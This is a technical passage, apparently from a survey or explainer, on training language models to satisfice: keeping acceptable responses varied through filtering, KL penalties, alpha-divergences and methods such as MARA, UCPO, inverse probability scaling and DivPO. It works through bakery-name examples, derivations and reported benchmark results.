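The thresholds apply to averages, so they are weaker than a rubric's essential criteria. Suppose a reference model gives two responses equally often. The first scores 1 for helpfulness and −20 for harmlessness, and the second scores 0 and −4. With β = 1 and no threshold, the solution gives the first response 73% of the time, and the average harmlessness is −15.7.

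A threshold of −12 makes λ equal to 0.0625 and lowers the first response's share to 50%. The average score is then −12, so the model meets the threshold even though half of its responses score −20. Requiring every response to score at least −12 would exclude them.

The researchers chose a threshold of −12 by checking how scores related to harmlessness. They had a model answer prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for testing helpfulness and harmlessness, and scored the answers with a reward model whose scores ran from −36 to 0. They then divided the scores into six bands and asked GPT-4 which answers were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. This ties an otherwise arbitrary score to a rate of harmless answers, and a trainer could do the same with human judgements. But a threshold at which up to one in ten accepted answers is harmful may be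 too low for dangerous requests.

For the main comparisons, the researchers used a second standard, setting each threshold so that GPT-4 rated SITAlign's answers at least as good as a baseline model's on the relevant quality half the time. For harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, this also gave a threshold of −12.

On that dataset, SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of MOD, a method that maximizes a weighted combination of the scores. The win-tie rate is the share of comparisons with the baseline that a method won or tied according to GPT-4. It isn't clear whether the 22.3% means percentage points or a relative increase. MOD did better on harmlessness. Raising SITAlign's threshold further made its answers less helpful, while the improvement in harmlessness levelled off. This supports treating harmlessness as something a model can have enough of, although GPT-4 both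 helped to choose the threshold and judged the results.

SITAlign satisfices on harmlessness but still maximizes helpfulness, so with a small β nearly all the probability can go to one harmless answer, even if many others would have satisfied the user.

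## Keeping the model's own proportions among acceptable responses

A rubric or a minimum score decides which responses are acceptable, but not how often to give each one. The filtered model supplies the missing rule by keeping the reference model's own proportions. If a(y) is the reference probability of a response y, and Z is again the total probability of acceptable responses, the filtered model gives each acceptable response the probability

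p(y) = a(y) / Z

and gives every other response zero. Dymetman uses an example with five possible outputs, which the reference model produces with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three pass, so Z is 0.50 and the filtered probabilities are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

Of all the distributions that never fail, the filtered model is the closest to the reference model. For any distribution q that gives only acceptable responses,

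KL(q ‖ a) = KL(q ‖ p) + log(1/Z).

The last term does not depend on q, and KL(q ‖ p) is zero only when q is the filtered model. In the example, the filtered model is at a distance of log 2, or 0.69, from the reference model, while a model that always gives the first output is at a distance of 2.30.

### Drawing until a response passes

The simplest way to sample from the filtered model is to draw responses from the reference model and return the first one that passes. The chance of returning y on the first draw is a(y). The chance of failing once and then returning y is (1 − Z)a(y), the chance of failing twice first is (1 − Z)²a(y), and so on. The total is

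a(y) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = a(y) / Z.

Sampling responses from the model until one is acceptable is Simon's satisficing search with random proposals. Simon had no theory of the order of search, but here the proposals come from a known distribution, so taking the first acceptable one also determines how often each response is chosen.

The search takes 1/Z draws on average, which is two in the five-output example but can be far more. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, had the small open model Gemma-2B write 30-token texts and accepted only those containing the word "amazing". About 0.23% passed, so each accepted text took around 435 draws on average. At that rate, one search in ten would take more than 1,000 draws.

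Blocking unacceptable words as the model writes takes much less computation than filtering finished responses, but it changes the proportions among the acceptable ones. Suppose a model begins a bakery name with "Golden" half the time and "Rye" half the time. After "Golden" it writes "Arches" 90% of the time, which the baker can't use, and "Loaf" 10% of the time. After "Rye" it always writes "House". If the system discards every finished "Golden Arches", the remaining names are "Golden Loaf" 9% of the time and "Rye House" 91%. If the system only blocks the word "Arches", the model still starts with "Golden" half the time and then has to write "Loaf", so the two names come up equally often.

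To get the proportions right, the model would have to calculate at the first word how likely each beginning is to lead to an acceptable ending. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes exact word-by-word sampling of this sort as infeasible and develops approximations.

Training can't always solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues proved that for some reference models and verifiers, no model that computes each next token in reasonable time can match the filtered model. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some puzzles are much harder to solve than to check. It uses a reference model that writes a puzzle followed by an attempted solution, and a verifier that checks the attempt. The filtered model writes only puzzles that have solutions, so a model that reproduced its probabilities token by token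 could be used to determine whether any given puzzle has a solution.

Kim and colleagues therefore combined training with search. They trained a second model to approximate the filtered one, then drew from the second model until a text passed. The pass rate for "amazing" rose from 0.0023 to 0.416, which cut the average search from 435 draws to between two and three. Every returned text still contained the word, although the proportions were no longer exact. The two errors are linked by the equation

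KL(filtered ‖ trained) = KL(filtered ‖ returned) + log(1 / pass rate),

where "trained" is the second model and "returned" is the distribution of the texts that pass. Neither term on the right can be negative, so bringing the second model closer to the filtered one limits both the distortion and the cost of searching.

Asking the model to use the word "amazing" also raised the pass rate, but made the texts less varied. The average similarity between texts was 0.365 for the filtered model, 0.372 for the trained model with search and 0.488 for the prompted model with search. The prompted model also tended to put "amazing" near the beginning. Telling a model to meet a criterion can therefore change much else about its responses.

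### What a KL penalty aims at

A pass/fail reward alone doesn't favour the filtered model over any other distribution that always passes, but a KL penalty breaks the tie. With a reward r(y) and a penalty of weight β, the best possible distribution is proportional to

a(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

When r(y) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, this multiplies the probability of every acceptable response by exp(1/β) before rescaling. The proportions among acceptable responses stay the same for every β, and only the failure rate changes. In the five-output example, responses from the best distribution pass 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99.3% of the time when β is 0.2. As β approaches zero, the best distribution approaches the filtered model. When β is exactly zero, the penalty disappears, and all distributions that produce only acceptable responses tie again.

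Dymetman recommends choosing a target pass rate and working out β from it, since the same β gives different pass rates for different requests. For a target of 90%, β should be about 0.45 if the reference model's responses pass half the time, but about 0.23 if they pass a tenth of the time.

All this depends on acceptable responses having exactly equal rewards. If a reward model scores two bakery names at 2.00 and 1.99, the best distribution multiplies the first name's probability relative to the second's by exp(0.01/β). That factor is about 22,000 when β = 0.001, a value that *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes as commonly used. To get the filtered model, a trainer has to turn the scores into passes and failures first.

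### When the model can't represent the target

The formula gives the best of all possible distributions, but a neural network may be able to represent only some of them. Training then searches for the best one the network can represent, which can be very different from the filtered model.

Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for the five-output example. The faithful policy keeps the filtered proportions but fails 7% of the time. The lopsided policy has probabilities 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01 and 0.01, so it fails only 2% of the time but usually gives the third output. The training score is the pass rate minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model.

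| Policy | Pass rate | KL from reference | Score, β = 0.1 | Score, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Faithful | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Lopsided | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.968 |

The filtered model scores best in both columns. If the network can't represent it, the faithful policy scores best at β = 0.1 and the lopsided one at β = 0.01. The order switches at a β of about 0.064, below which the lopsided policy's five extra percentage points of passes outweigh the whole difference in KL divergence. Yet turning the faithful policy into the filtered model would mean moving only 7% of its probability, compared with 54% for the lopsided policy.

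Lopsided policies are also easier to learn. A model can repeat one acceptable response by memorizing only which token follows each prefix of it, but to match the filtered model it has to learn the right probabilities at every point where acceptable responses diverge.

Dymetman tested this on a problem small enough to calculate exactly. The outputs were sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence was acceptable if its first and last digits were the same. Nine of the 27 possible sequences were acceptable, and the reference model produced one of them about 35% of the time. The trained model chose each digit based only on the one before it, so it could not use the first digit when choosing the third.

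A model with this limitation can still pass by repeating one digit. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone, and at β = 0.01, 99.6%. The filtered model gives almost half its probability to the six acceptable sequences that the trained model had almost stopped producing. By the earlier measure of variety, the filtered model has about 7.4 effective sequences, while the trained model ended with barely more than one.

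The limited model could have stayed closer to the filtered proportions. At small β, matching the filtered model would require moving 67% of its probability, compared with only 37% for the best policy of the same type that Dymetman found. But with so little memory, the model couldn't be both reliable and varied. Another policy of this type, chosen to minimize KL(filtered ‖ trained), passed only 39% of the time, hardly better than the reference model.

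Modern language models can see everything they have written, so this example exaggerates their difficulty. Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. But a model that saw both earlier digits, and so could represent the filtered model exactly, also collapsed when training started from the reference model with a small β. The strong early push towards passing drove it to a few sequences before it could learn the right proportions. Training it first with a moderate β reduced the problem considerably.

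### Training towards the filtered model directly

KL(trained ‖ filtered) is infinite if the trained model has any chance of failing, because the filtered model gives failures zero probability. Language models practically always have some chance of failing, so this quantity can't guide their training. One remedy is to swap the two distributions. KL(filtered ‖ trained) is usually finite, and it becomes large when the trained model rarely gives responses that the filtered model gives often. It is 0.07 for the faithful policy and 0.91 for the lopsided one.

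This idea predates the current interest in reasoning models. Muhammad Khalifa, Hady Elsahar and Marc Dymetman used it in 2021 for controlled text generation, for example to make a model include a particular word. Their training algorithm came from work that Tetiana Parshakova, Jean-Marc Andreoli and Dymetman published in 2019.

Another common and simpler way to train toward the filtered model is to sample responses from the reference model, discard the failures and train the model to imitate the rest. This works poorly when few responses pass, because little is left to imitate. In the "amazing" experiment, this method stopped improving well before the one that sampled from the model during training.

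Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, generalized the approach with α-divergences, a family of measures that runs from KL(filtered ‖ trained) at α = 0 to KL(trained ‖ filtered) as α approaches 1. The model writes some responses, and each one earns

(p(y) / π(y))^(1 − α) − 1,

where p(y) is its filtered probability and π(y) its current probability. Kruszewski and colleagues cap this reward at 10, because otherwise training is unstable when α is small. They also have to estimate Z for each problem, and found that the four responses already sampled for training served about as well as a separate sample of 128.

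If the current model is the lopsided policy, the rewards are as follows.

| Output | Filtered probability | Current probability | Reward, α = 0 | Reward, α = 0.5 | Reward, α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| Second | 0.44 | 0.05 | 7.80 | 1.97 | 0.002 |
| Third | 0.36 | 0.88 | −0.59 | −0.36 | −0.001 |
| Fourth or fifth | 0 | 0.01 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0, training makes the two neglected outputs more common and the third rarer, even though the third is also acceptable. At α = 0.999, all three acceptable outputs receive nearly the same reward, so training amounts to training on an ordinary pass/fail reward with no KL penalty.

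Kruszewski and colleagues also split the α-divergence into two parts. One depends only on the trained model's pass rate, and the other measures how far the relative probabilities it gives acceptable responses are from the filtered model's. As α approaches 1, the pass-rate part outweighs the other, so a trainer can use α to set how much reliability to give up for breadth.

### Results on formal proofs

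Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 10,000 problems, and tested it on 200 others with 256 attempts at each. Pass@1 measures precision, and pass@256 measures coverage, which here means the share of problems the model solved at least once.

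| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO without a penalty made single attempts more reliable but left the model unable to solve some problems that it had solved before training. With α = 0.25, the model improved on both measures. Raising α increased precision and reduced coverage, as the theory predicts, though the trend was not perfectly smooth.

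The differences in coverage come from small numbers of problems, each worth half a percentage point. The model trained with α = 0.25 solved 15 more problems than the one trained with GRPO and no penalty, but only four more than the untrained model and three more than GRPO with β = 0.1. A version of GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs scored 67.7% and 86.0%, about the same as α = 0.9. So an ordinary KL penalty or a bonus for unlikely proofs gave much of the benefit.

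The proofs also varied more with α = 0.25 than with GRPO and no penalty. For each problem, the researchers counted how often the 256 attempts used each premise (an earlier result that a proof relies on). The average entropy of premise use was equivalent to that of about 63 equally common premises for the untrained model, 48 with α = 0.25, and 13 with GRPO and no penalty. These counts include failed attempts, so some of the lost variety may have been in wrong proofs.

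None of the trained models came close to the filtered model, which would succeed on every attempt at any problem the reference model can solve. The model trained with α = 0.25 failed 38% of the time. These failures matter little in Lean, where the computer can discard failed proofs. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that weaker adherence to the verifier would be more worrying when training a model to follow a policy on acceptable behaviour. If the verifier is available when the model is in use, sampling responses until one passes removes the remaining failures.

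Researchers disagree about why models lose breadth. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss to the order of the distributions in the usual KL objective, which they say makes a model concentrate on part of the target. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens when a model is too limited to match the target, and that a flexible enough model can match it with either order. The Lean results don't settle the disagreement, because GRPO without a penalty has no KL term that could cause the loss, and Kruszewski and colleagues say they haven't separated the effect of α on the best reachable model from its effect on the path training takes. They suggest starting with a low α and raising it gradually. If the final model kept more variety than one trained with a high α throughout, the path would be part of the explanation.

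### The narrowness that filtering keeps

Even a perfect copy of the filtered model can be very narrow. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that if two responses earn the same reward, the best distribution under a KL penalty keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model compares time to a river 800 times for every time it compares it to a glacier, and both metaphors are acceptable, the filtered model does the same. Better exploration during training wouldn't correct this imbalance, because it is part of the target.

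The reference model may also have already lost much of its variety, as the fully trained Olmo 3 models had, so filtering its responses would start from a narrower range. A trainer could filter the pretrained model's responses instead, but fewer would pass, so the trainer would have to sample more to get each acceptable one.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about KL penalties in a theoretical study of planning tasks. Staying close to a reasonably capable reference model preserves variety but somewhat reduces accuracy on the training problems. If the reference model is weak, the penalty can hinder learning.

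The main reply is that filtering keeps every acceptable response the reference model can give and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The target is also explicit, so a critic can trace an imbalance to the reference model and argue for a different one.

The proportions may also be worth keeping. A translation may be rare in the reference model's output because it is stilted, or a proof step because it usually leads nowhere. Some rare responses pass only because the verifier made a mistake, and keeping them rare limits the damage. But this argument is weak for the glacier metaphor. If people would like it as much as the river metaphor, it is probably rare because of an accident of the training data or earlier training, and the filtered model has no way to correct that. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a small change to the reward can make an equal split optimal instead.

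## Giving every acceptable response equal probability

If the acceptable set contains 100 responses, an equal split means the model gives each one 1% of the time. Three recent training methods are designed to produce this split or something close to it, and they are based on different explanations of why models come to give a narrow range of responses.

### Raising the reward of rare responses

Under a KL penalty, the best distribution multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β). Two responses therefore end up equally likely if the rarer one earns just enough extra reward to offset its rarity. GX-Chen and colleagues turned this into a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The trainer sets a threshold on the reward and picks an anchor z, which is the response above the threshold with the highest reference probability. Responses below the threshold keep their rewards.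 A response y that reaches the threshold gets

r(z) + β × (log a(z) − log a(y)),

where a is again the reference probability.

For the bakery model, suppose that β is 0.1 and every usable name earns 1. "Golden Loaf" is the anchor.

| Name | Reference probability | Reward under MARA | Best share without MARA | Best share with MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Loaf | 0.30 | 1.000 | 60% | 33% |
| Morning Crumb | 0.15 | 1.069 | 30% | 33% |
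| Rye and Shine | 0.05 | 1.179 | 10% | 33% |

The unusable names still earn 0, and together they keep a probability of about 1 in 40,000.

MARA is a satisficing method in the strict sense, because once a response reaches the threshold, its own score no longer affects its probability. Two names that score 2.00 and 1.99 get equal probability, even when β is so small that ordinary training would make the model produce the first name nearly every time.

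GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a model that had to pick 1 or 2 at random and earned the same reward for either. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the training runs ended with the model giving only one number, usually 1, which was already the more likely answer at the start. With MARA, many runs ended with the model giving 1 and 2 nearly equally often.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on real chat requests, using a reward model to score its responses. They tested it on NoveltyBench's own prompts by counting the different answers among ten responses. In this experiment, MARA modified RLOO, a reinforcement learning method.

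| Training | Score from a second reward model | Different answers in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL order | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL order | 1.60 | 4.62 |

Each count has a standard error of about 0.25, so the gain with the usual KL order could be due to chance. The reversed order did better, but the proof that MARA leads to equal shares covers only the usual order. Both versions' outputs were less varied than the untrained model's when measured by the average distance between embeddings.

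The threshold for an acceptable response also moved during this experiment. GX-Chen and colleagues set it for each batch at an upper percentile of that batch's rewards, so it rose as the model improved, like the aspiration level in Simon's theory. A response that was acceptable early in training could become unacceptable later.

The third test, in drug discovery, used a model that writes molecules as strings of characters. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein, resemblance to known drugs and ease of synthesis. Given 10,000 evaluations of the reward, MARA found an average of 6,834 different molecules scoring above 0.80, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, an established method. Above 0.85, the figures were 1,796 and 1,614, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On a stricter version of the task, MARA was ahead at the main setting, but REINVENT found slightly more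 molecules above 0.85 when the researchers changed one training setting. The overall structure of MARA's molecules was no more varied than that of REINVENT's.

### Collapse without a KL penalty

MARA's adjustment is proportional to β, so it vanishes without a KL penalty (β = 0). Lochab and colleagues study that case and explain the collapse as a four-step cycle.

It starts with sampling. If the bakery model writes eight names, "Golden Loaf" appears 2.4 times on average, "Morning Crumb" 1.2 times and "Rye and Shine" 0.4 times. Next, GRPO gives every passing response the same credit, so "Golden Loaf" gets six times as much reinforcement in total as "Rye and Shine". This widens the gap between them. For two correct responses with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the expected change in log(π₁/π₂) is

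η × A × K × (π₁ − π₂),

where η is the step size, A the credit for a correct response and K the number of responses in the group. A wider gap then leads to a more uneven sample next time.

The last step makes the loss practically permanent. A response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. In the other groups, it gets no reinforcement and loses probability to the responses that are reinforced. Lochab and colleagues compare the process to Pólya's urn, in which every ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour.

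In their toy setting, when the three correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most common one came to dominate in all five runs. When the three started equal, one still came to dominate, but which one was arbitrary.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, instead conclude that GRPO leaves the ratio between the probabilities of two correct responses unchanged on average, and that variety is lost only through random sampling in each batch. The two analyses use different models of an update. Lochab and colleagues give each response its own adjustable score, and a common response's score changes more. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use equations in which the probabilities of equally rewarded responses grow by the same percentage. In both models, sampling noise eventually leads to collapse. Neither fits a real network exactly, because a real network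 shares its weights among all its responses.

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute unequal probabilities to the target, which under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's imbalance. Lochab and colleagues argue that training drifts away from equal shares even though the reward allows them. Both effects were probably present in the experiment with 1 and 2. The lopsided target would explain a preference for 1. It would not explain why a few runs ended up giving only 2, but sampling noise could.

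### Two arguments for equal shares

Lochab and colleagues also argue that equal shares are the right target, first because they are the most robust to losing responses. If up to s of m acceptable responses stop working, equal shares leave at least a fraction 1 − s/m of the model's output usable. Every other distribution leaves less in the worst case, when the lost responses are the ones the model gives most often. Suppose a model suggests three bakery names with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. If another business registers the most common one, "Golden Loaf", 40% of the model's output is still usable. With equal shares, 67% would be usable whichever name was lost.

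The argument assumes that only the worst case matters and that responses fail one at a time. Suppose 90 of 100 acceptable proofs use the same lemma, and a teacher forbids it. Giving each proof equal probability leaves 10% of the output acceptable, whereas giving equal probability to the two approaches, with and without the lemma, would leave 50%.

The second argument adds an entropy bonus to the pass/fail reward. Lochab and colleagues state that if the bonus has a small enough weight c, the best distribution splits all the probability equally among the correct responses. Correct responses do get equal probability, but GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for the same objective also gives every incorrect response some probability. Each correct response is exp(1/c) times as likely as each incorrect one. With three correct responses, 17 incorrect ones and c = 0.2, the incorrect ones together get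 3.7% of the probability. Their share approaches zero only as c approaches zero.

In real text, incorrect responses vastly outnumber correct ones. If there are 10¹⁰⁰ times as many, the weight on the entropy bonus must be below about 0.0043 for most of the model's responses to be correct. The argument also assumes much of its conclusion, since entropy is by definition highest when all probabilities are equal. Someone who sees no value in spreading probability evenly has no reason to add the bonus.

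### Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization

To avoid rewarding incorrect responses for variety, Lochab and colleagues' method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), measures evenness only within the correct set. It maximizes

log Z − τ × KL(u ‖ q),

where Z is the total probability of correct responses, q their current shares, u equal shares and τ the weight of the penalty. Neither term can be above zero. Both reach zero only when every response is correct and all the shares are equal, so that is the single best distribution for any positive τ.

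In training, UCPO takes the total credit that GRPO would give to the n correct responses in a group and divides it differently. Response i gets the fraction

(1 − τ)/n + τ × (1/qᵢ) / Σ(1/qⱼ),

where the sum runs over the correct responses in the group. Suppose that ten sampled bakery names pass, with "Golden Loaf" appearing six times, "Morning Crumb" three times and "Rye and Shine" once. GRPO would divide the credit 60%, 30% and 10%. With τ = 0.2, UCPO divides it 55%, 31% and 15%.

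"Golden Loaf" still gets the most credit. By the drift formula, its lead over "Rye and Shine" keeps growing, but at 80% of the previous rate. The exact gradient of UCPO's objective would do better because it also lowers each response in proportion to its current probability. Once more than 80% of responses pass, this would make the shares more equal. But the positive and negative credits in a GRPO group add up to zero, which cancels that part of the gradient.

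UCPO also has no effect when every response in a group passes, because GRPO then has no credit to redistribute. If a model already passes nearly every time, it can only improve how it chooses among acceptable responses, and UCPO can't help with that in most groups.

Lochab and colleagues trained three open models on 10,000 competition-style mathematics problems, with groups of eight responses, τ = 0.2 and no KL penalty. They tested the models on five benchmarks, with 64 attempts at each problem: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH 500 and OlympiadBench. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks.

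| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.75 | 39.71 | 74.81 | 78.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.38 | 47.62 | 79.69 | 83.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.05 | 33.94 | 68.37 | 73.19 |

With UCPO, all three models solved more problems within 64 attempts. But the smallest model's single-attempt accuracy fell by two points, while that of the other two hardly changed.

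Some of these gains come from very few problems. The largest gain that Lochab and colleagues highlight is ten points on AIME 2024 for the larger DeepSeek model, or three problems out of 30. One AIME problem changes the five-benchmark average by two thirds of a point. UCPO's lead over the best of five other methods for preserving variety was between 0.2 and 0.8 points, or about one AIME problem at most.

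The solutions also seemed more varied. Lochab and colleagues measured the share of formulas in a correct solution that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem. The average rose from 0.182 with GRPO to 0.215 with UCPO. A model with fewer correct solutions will tend to score higher on this measure, because each solution has fewer others to overlap with. The smallest model's fall in accuracy may therefore explain part of its rise.

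In theory, the same distribution is optimal for every positive τ, but the choice of τ affected results in practice. On four of the benchmarks, the smallest model's average pass@64 was 81.85 with GRPO, 84.50 with τ = 0.2 and 80.85 with τ = 0.5. Lochab and colleagues suggest that a large τ makes the weights noisy by overemphasizing the least likely responses.

### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, also attribute mode collapse to the extra reinforcement that common outcomes receive. Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome.

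If a group contains six copies of "Golden Loaf" and two of "Morning Crumb", and all eight pass, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The scaled rewards are 1.33 and 4, and their average over the eight responses is 2. GRPO therefore makes "Golden Loaf" less likely and "Morning Crumb" more likely, whereas UCPO would change nothing. If each name appeared four times, all the scaled rewards would be equal and training would not change the shares.

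In theory, each outcome's probability becomes proportional to its reward, so a pass/fail reward makes all passing outcomes equally likely. Graded rewards are riskier. If ten excellent outcomes each earned 1 and a thousand poor ones each earned 0.01, the model would produce a poor outcome half the time.

Sinha and colleagues tested inverse probability scaling on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have a known, finite list of valid answers. In one kind, the model proposes arrangements of blocks that match a view from above. Samples from Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, covered 32% of the valid arrangements after training with GRPO and 90% with inverse probability scaling. The method also raised coverage from 16% to 44% on puzzles about cause and effect, and from 10% to 61% on puzzles about logical expressions.

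These gains are far larger than those of MARA or UCPO, but the method depends on estimating each outcome's probability from a small group. On the cause-and-effect puzzles, coverage rose from 18% with groups of four to 44% with groups of 16, then fell to 26% with groups of 32 and the same minimum estimated probability. With groups of 64, it was 42%.

### Equal shares of what?

Another of Sinha and colleagues' experiments shows how much the target depends on what counts as one response. An agent moves across a grid to one of two endpoints that earn the same reward, with 35 paths to the first and 7 to the second. Giving every path the same probability would send the agent to the first endpoint 83% of the time, while giving each endpoint the same probability would send it there half the time. An agent trained with GRPO almost always went to the first endpoint. One trained with inverse probability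 scaling reached the two about equally often, but still used only a few of the paths to each.

Text has the same ambiguity. A trainer could give equal probability to strings (exact sequences of characters), to meanings or to broad strategies, and the results would be very different.

#### Strings

If there is no limit on length, acceptable strings cannot all have the same probability. An acceptable story can usually be extended with another acceptable episode, so there are infinitely many acceptable stories. The probabilities of all acceptable stories must sum to 1, but if each had the same probability p, the sum would be zero if p were zero and would exceed 1 if p were above zero.

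A maximum length makes the set finite, which is how Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar justify their analysis. But the limit then determines how long most responses are, because long strings outnumber short ones. If each additional word doubles the number of acceptable stories, about half of them have the maximum length, and 99.9% are within nine words of it. A model that gave every acceptable story equal probability would almost never write a short one, and raising the limit from 1,000 words to 2,000 would roughly double the length of a typical story.

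A similar effect appears when a program splits a fixed text into tokens. A word can be one long token or several short ones, and *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) notes that choosing evenly among all possible splits tends to produce very long sequences of short tokens. The proposed fix is again a maximum length.

A trainer could instead set the probability of each length, then divide it equally among the acceptable strings of that length. This gives the trainer control over length, which equal shares for all the strings would not. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) uses a distribution of this kind, over strings of the letters a and b, to show how misleading the probability of a single string can be. If 1% of outputs are empty and 9% have ten letters, each of the 1,024 ten-letter strings has a probability of only about 0.009%. The empty string is then over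 100 times as likely as any one of them, even though ten-letter outputs are nine times as common as empty ones.

Lochab and colleagues' explanation of the collapse treats each "response" as a group of solutions with the same strategy, but UCPO's training weights use the probability of the whole token sequence. Suppose that two correct solutions have 200 and 300 tokens, both with an average log-probability of −0.3 per token. The shorter one is then e³⁰, or about ten trillion, times as likely as the longer one, so the redistributed credit goes almost entirely to the longer one, even if both use the same strategy. With five correct solutions in a group and τ = 0.2, the least likely one would get 1.8 times its usual credit and the others 0.8 times.

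MARA has another form of the same problem. Its bonus makes each long poem as likely as each short one, and there are far more long poems, so long poems get most of the total probability. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar make a similar objection to DPO, a common method for training on human preferences. In their analysis, DPO tends to even out the probabilities of preferred responses, which moves probability towards longer ones.

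Averaging the log-probability over the tokens, instead of summing it, can reduce the effect. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) does this when estimating how varied a model's answers are, so that long answers don't dominate. In UCPO or MARA, the same change would reduce the advantage of long responses, but the target would no longer give strings equal shares.

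#### Meanings and strategies

Giving every acceptable string equal probability also favors ideas that can be worded in many ways. Suppose the acceptable names for a bakery are "Golden Loaf", "The Golden Loaf", "Golden Loaf Bakery" and "Morning Crumb". Each name gets 25%, so the Golden Loaf idea gets 75% in total. Adding a fourth wording of it would raise its share to 80%, although the baker would have no new idea to consider.

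Grouping the wordings by idea first, as NoveltyBench does with its equivalence classes, gives each of the two ideas half the probability. Inverse probability scaling needs this grouping to work on open-ended text. Without it, if a model writes eight different stories, each string makes up one eighth of the sample, so the method scales every reward equally and changes nothing. HypoSpace avoids this problem because a program can check whether two answers have the same structure.

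For mathematics problems, *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) uses a language model as a judge to group solutions by their main strategy, then gives more credit to correct solutions whose strategy is rare in the group. This is closer to what Lochab and colleagues' theory describes, but the result depends on how finely the judge divides the strategies. If it classes algebra as one strategy and geometry as three, giving each strategy an equal share would make 75% of the solutions geometric, compared with half if it classed each as one strategy.

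Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar score how similar each pair of correct responses is, instead of sorting responses into strict groups. Their penalty adds up similarity × probability × probability over all pairs, including each response paired with itself. Suppose there are two river metaphors and one glacier metaphor, and the glacier has a similarity of 0 to both rivers. If the rivers have a similarity of 1, the penalty is smallest when they get half the probability between them and the glacier gets the other half. If their similarity is 0.5, the best shares are about 29% for each river and 43% for the glacier. If it is 0, each response gets a third.

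Adding an exact paraphrase therefore doesn't change an idea's total share, and a partly new idea gets partial credit. Someone still has to decide what makes two responses similar. Embeddings would probably place two river metaphors closer together than a river metaphor and a glacier metaphor, but they may also reflect length and style.

#### What becomes more common

Even with a perfect way of counting responses, giving each acceptable one equal probability can lower the average quality. If 10 of 100 acceptable names are excellent and the other 90 are barely good enough, the model gives an excellent one only 10% of the time. The reference model may have given excellent names more often, and the filtered model would have preserved that tendency.

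Verifier mistakes are more serious with equal shares than with filtering alone. Suppose the verifier mistakenly accepts a nonsensical name that has a probability of one in a million under the reference model. If half of the names sampled from the reference model pass, filtering only doubles this name's probability. But if the verifier accepts 100 names in total, equal shares raise it to 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times the original probability. A trainer who wants equal shares therefore needs a much more reliable verifier than one who only filters.

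## Diverse Preference Optimization: training toward unusual responses above a threshold

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta published in January 2025, trains a model on the most unusual of its good responses. They designed it to make good responses more likely than bad ones and to give all the good ones similar probabilities. They tested it on creative requests, such as inventing a person or planning a story.

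### Choosing the training pairs

DivPO changes only the training data of an existing method, direct preference optimization (DPO). Each DPO example contains a request, a chosen response and a rejected one. If π is the model in training and a the reference model, DPO minimizes

−log σ(β × [log(π(chosen) / a(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / a(rejected))]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This quantity falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the value used for DivPO, doubling the first probability and halving the second lowers it from 0.69 to 0.63.

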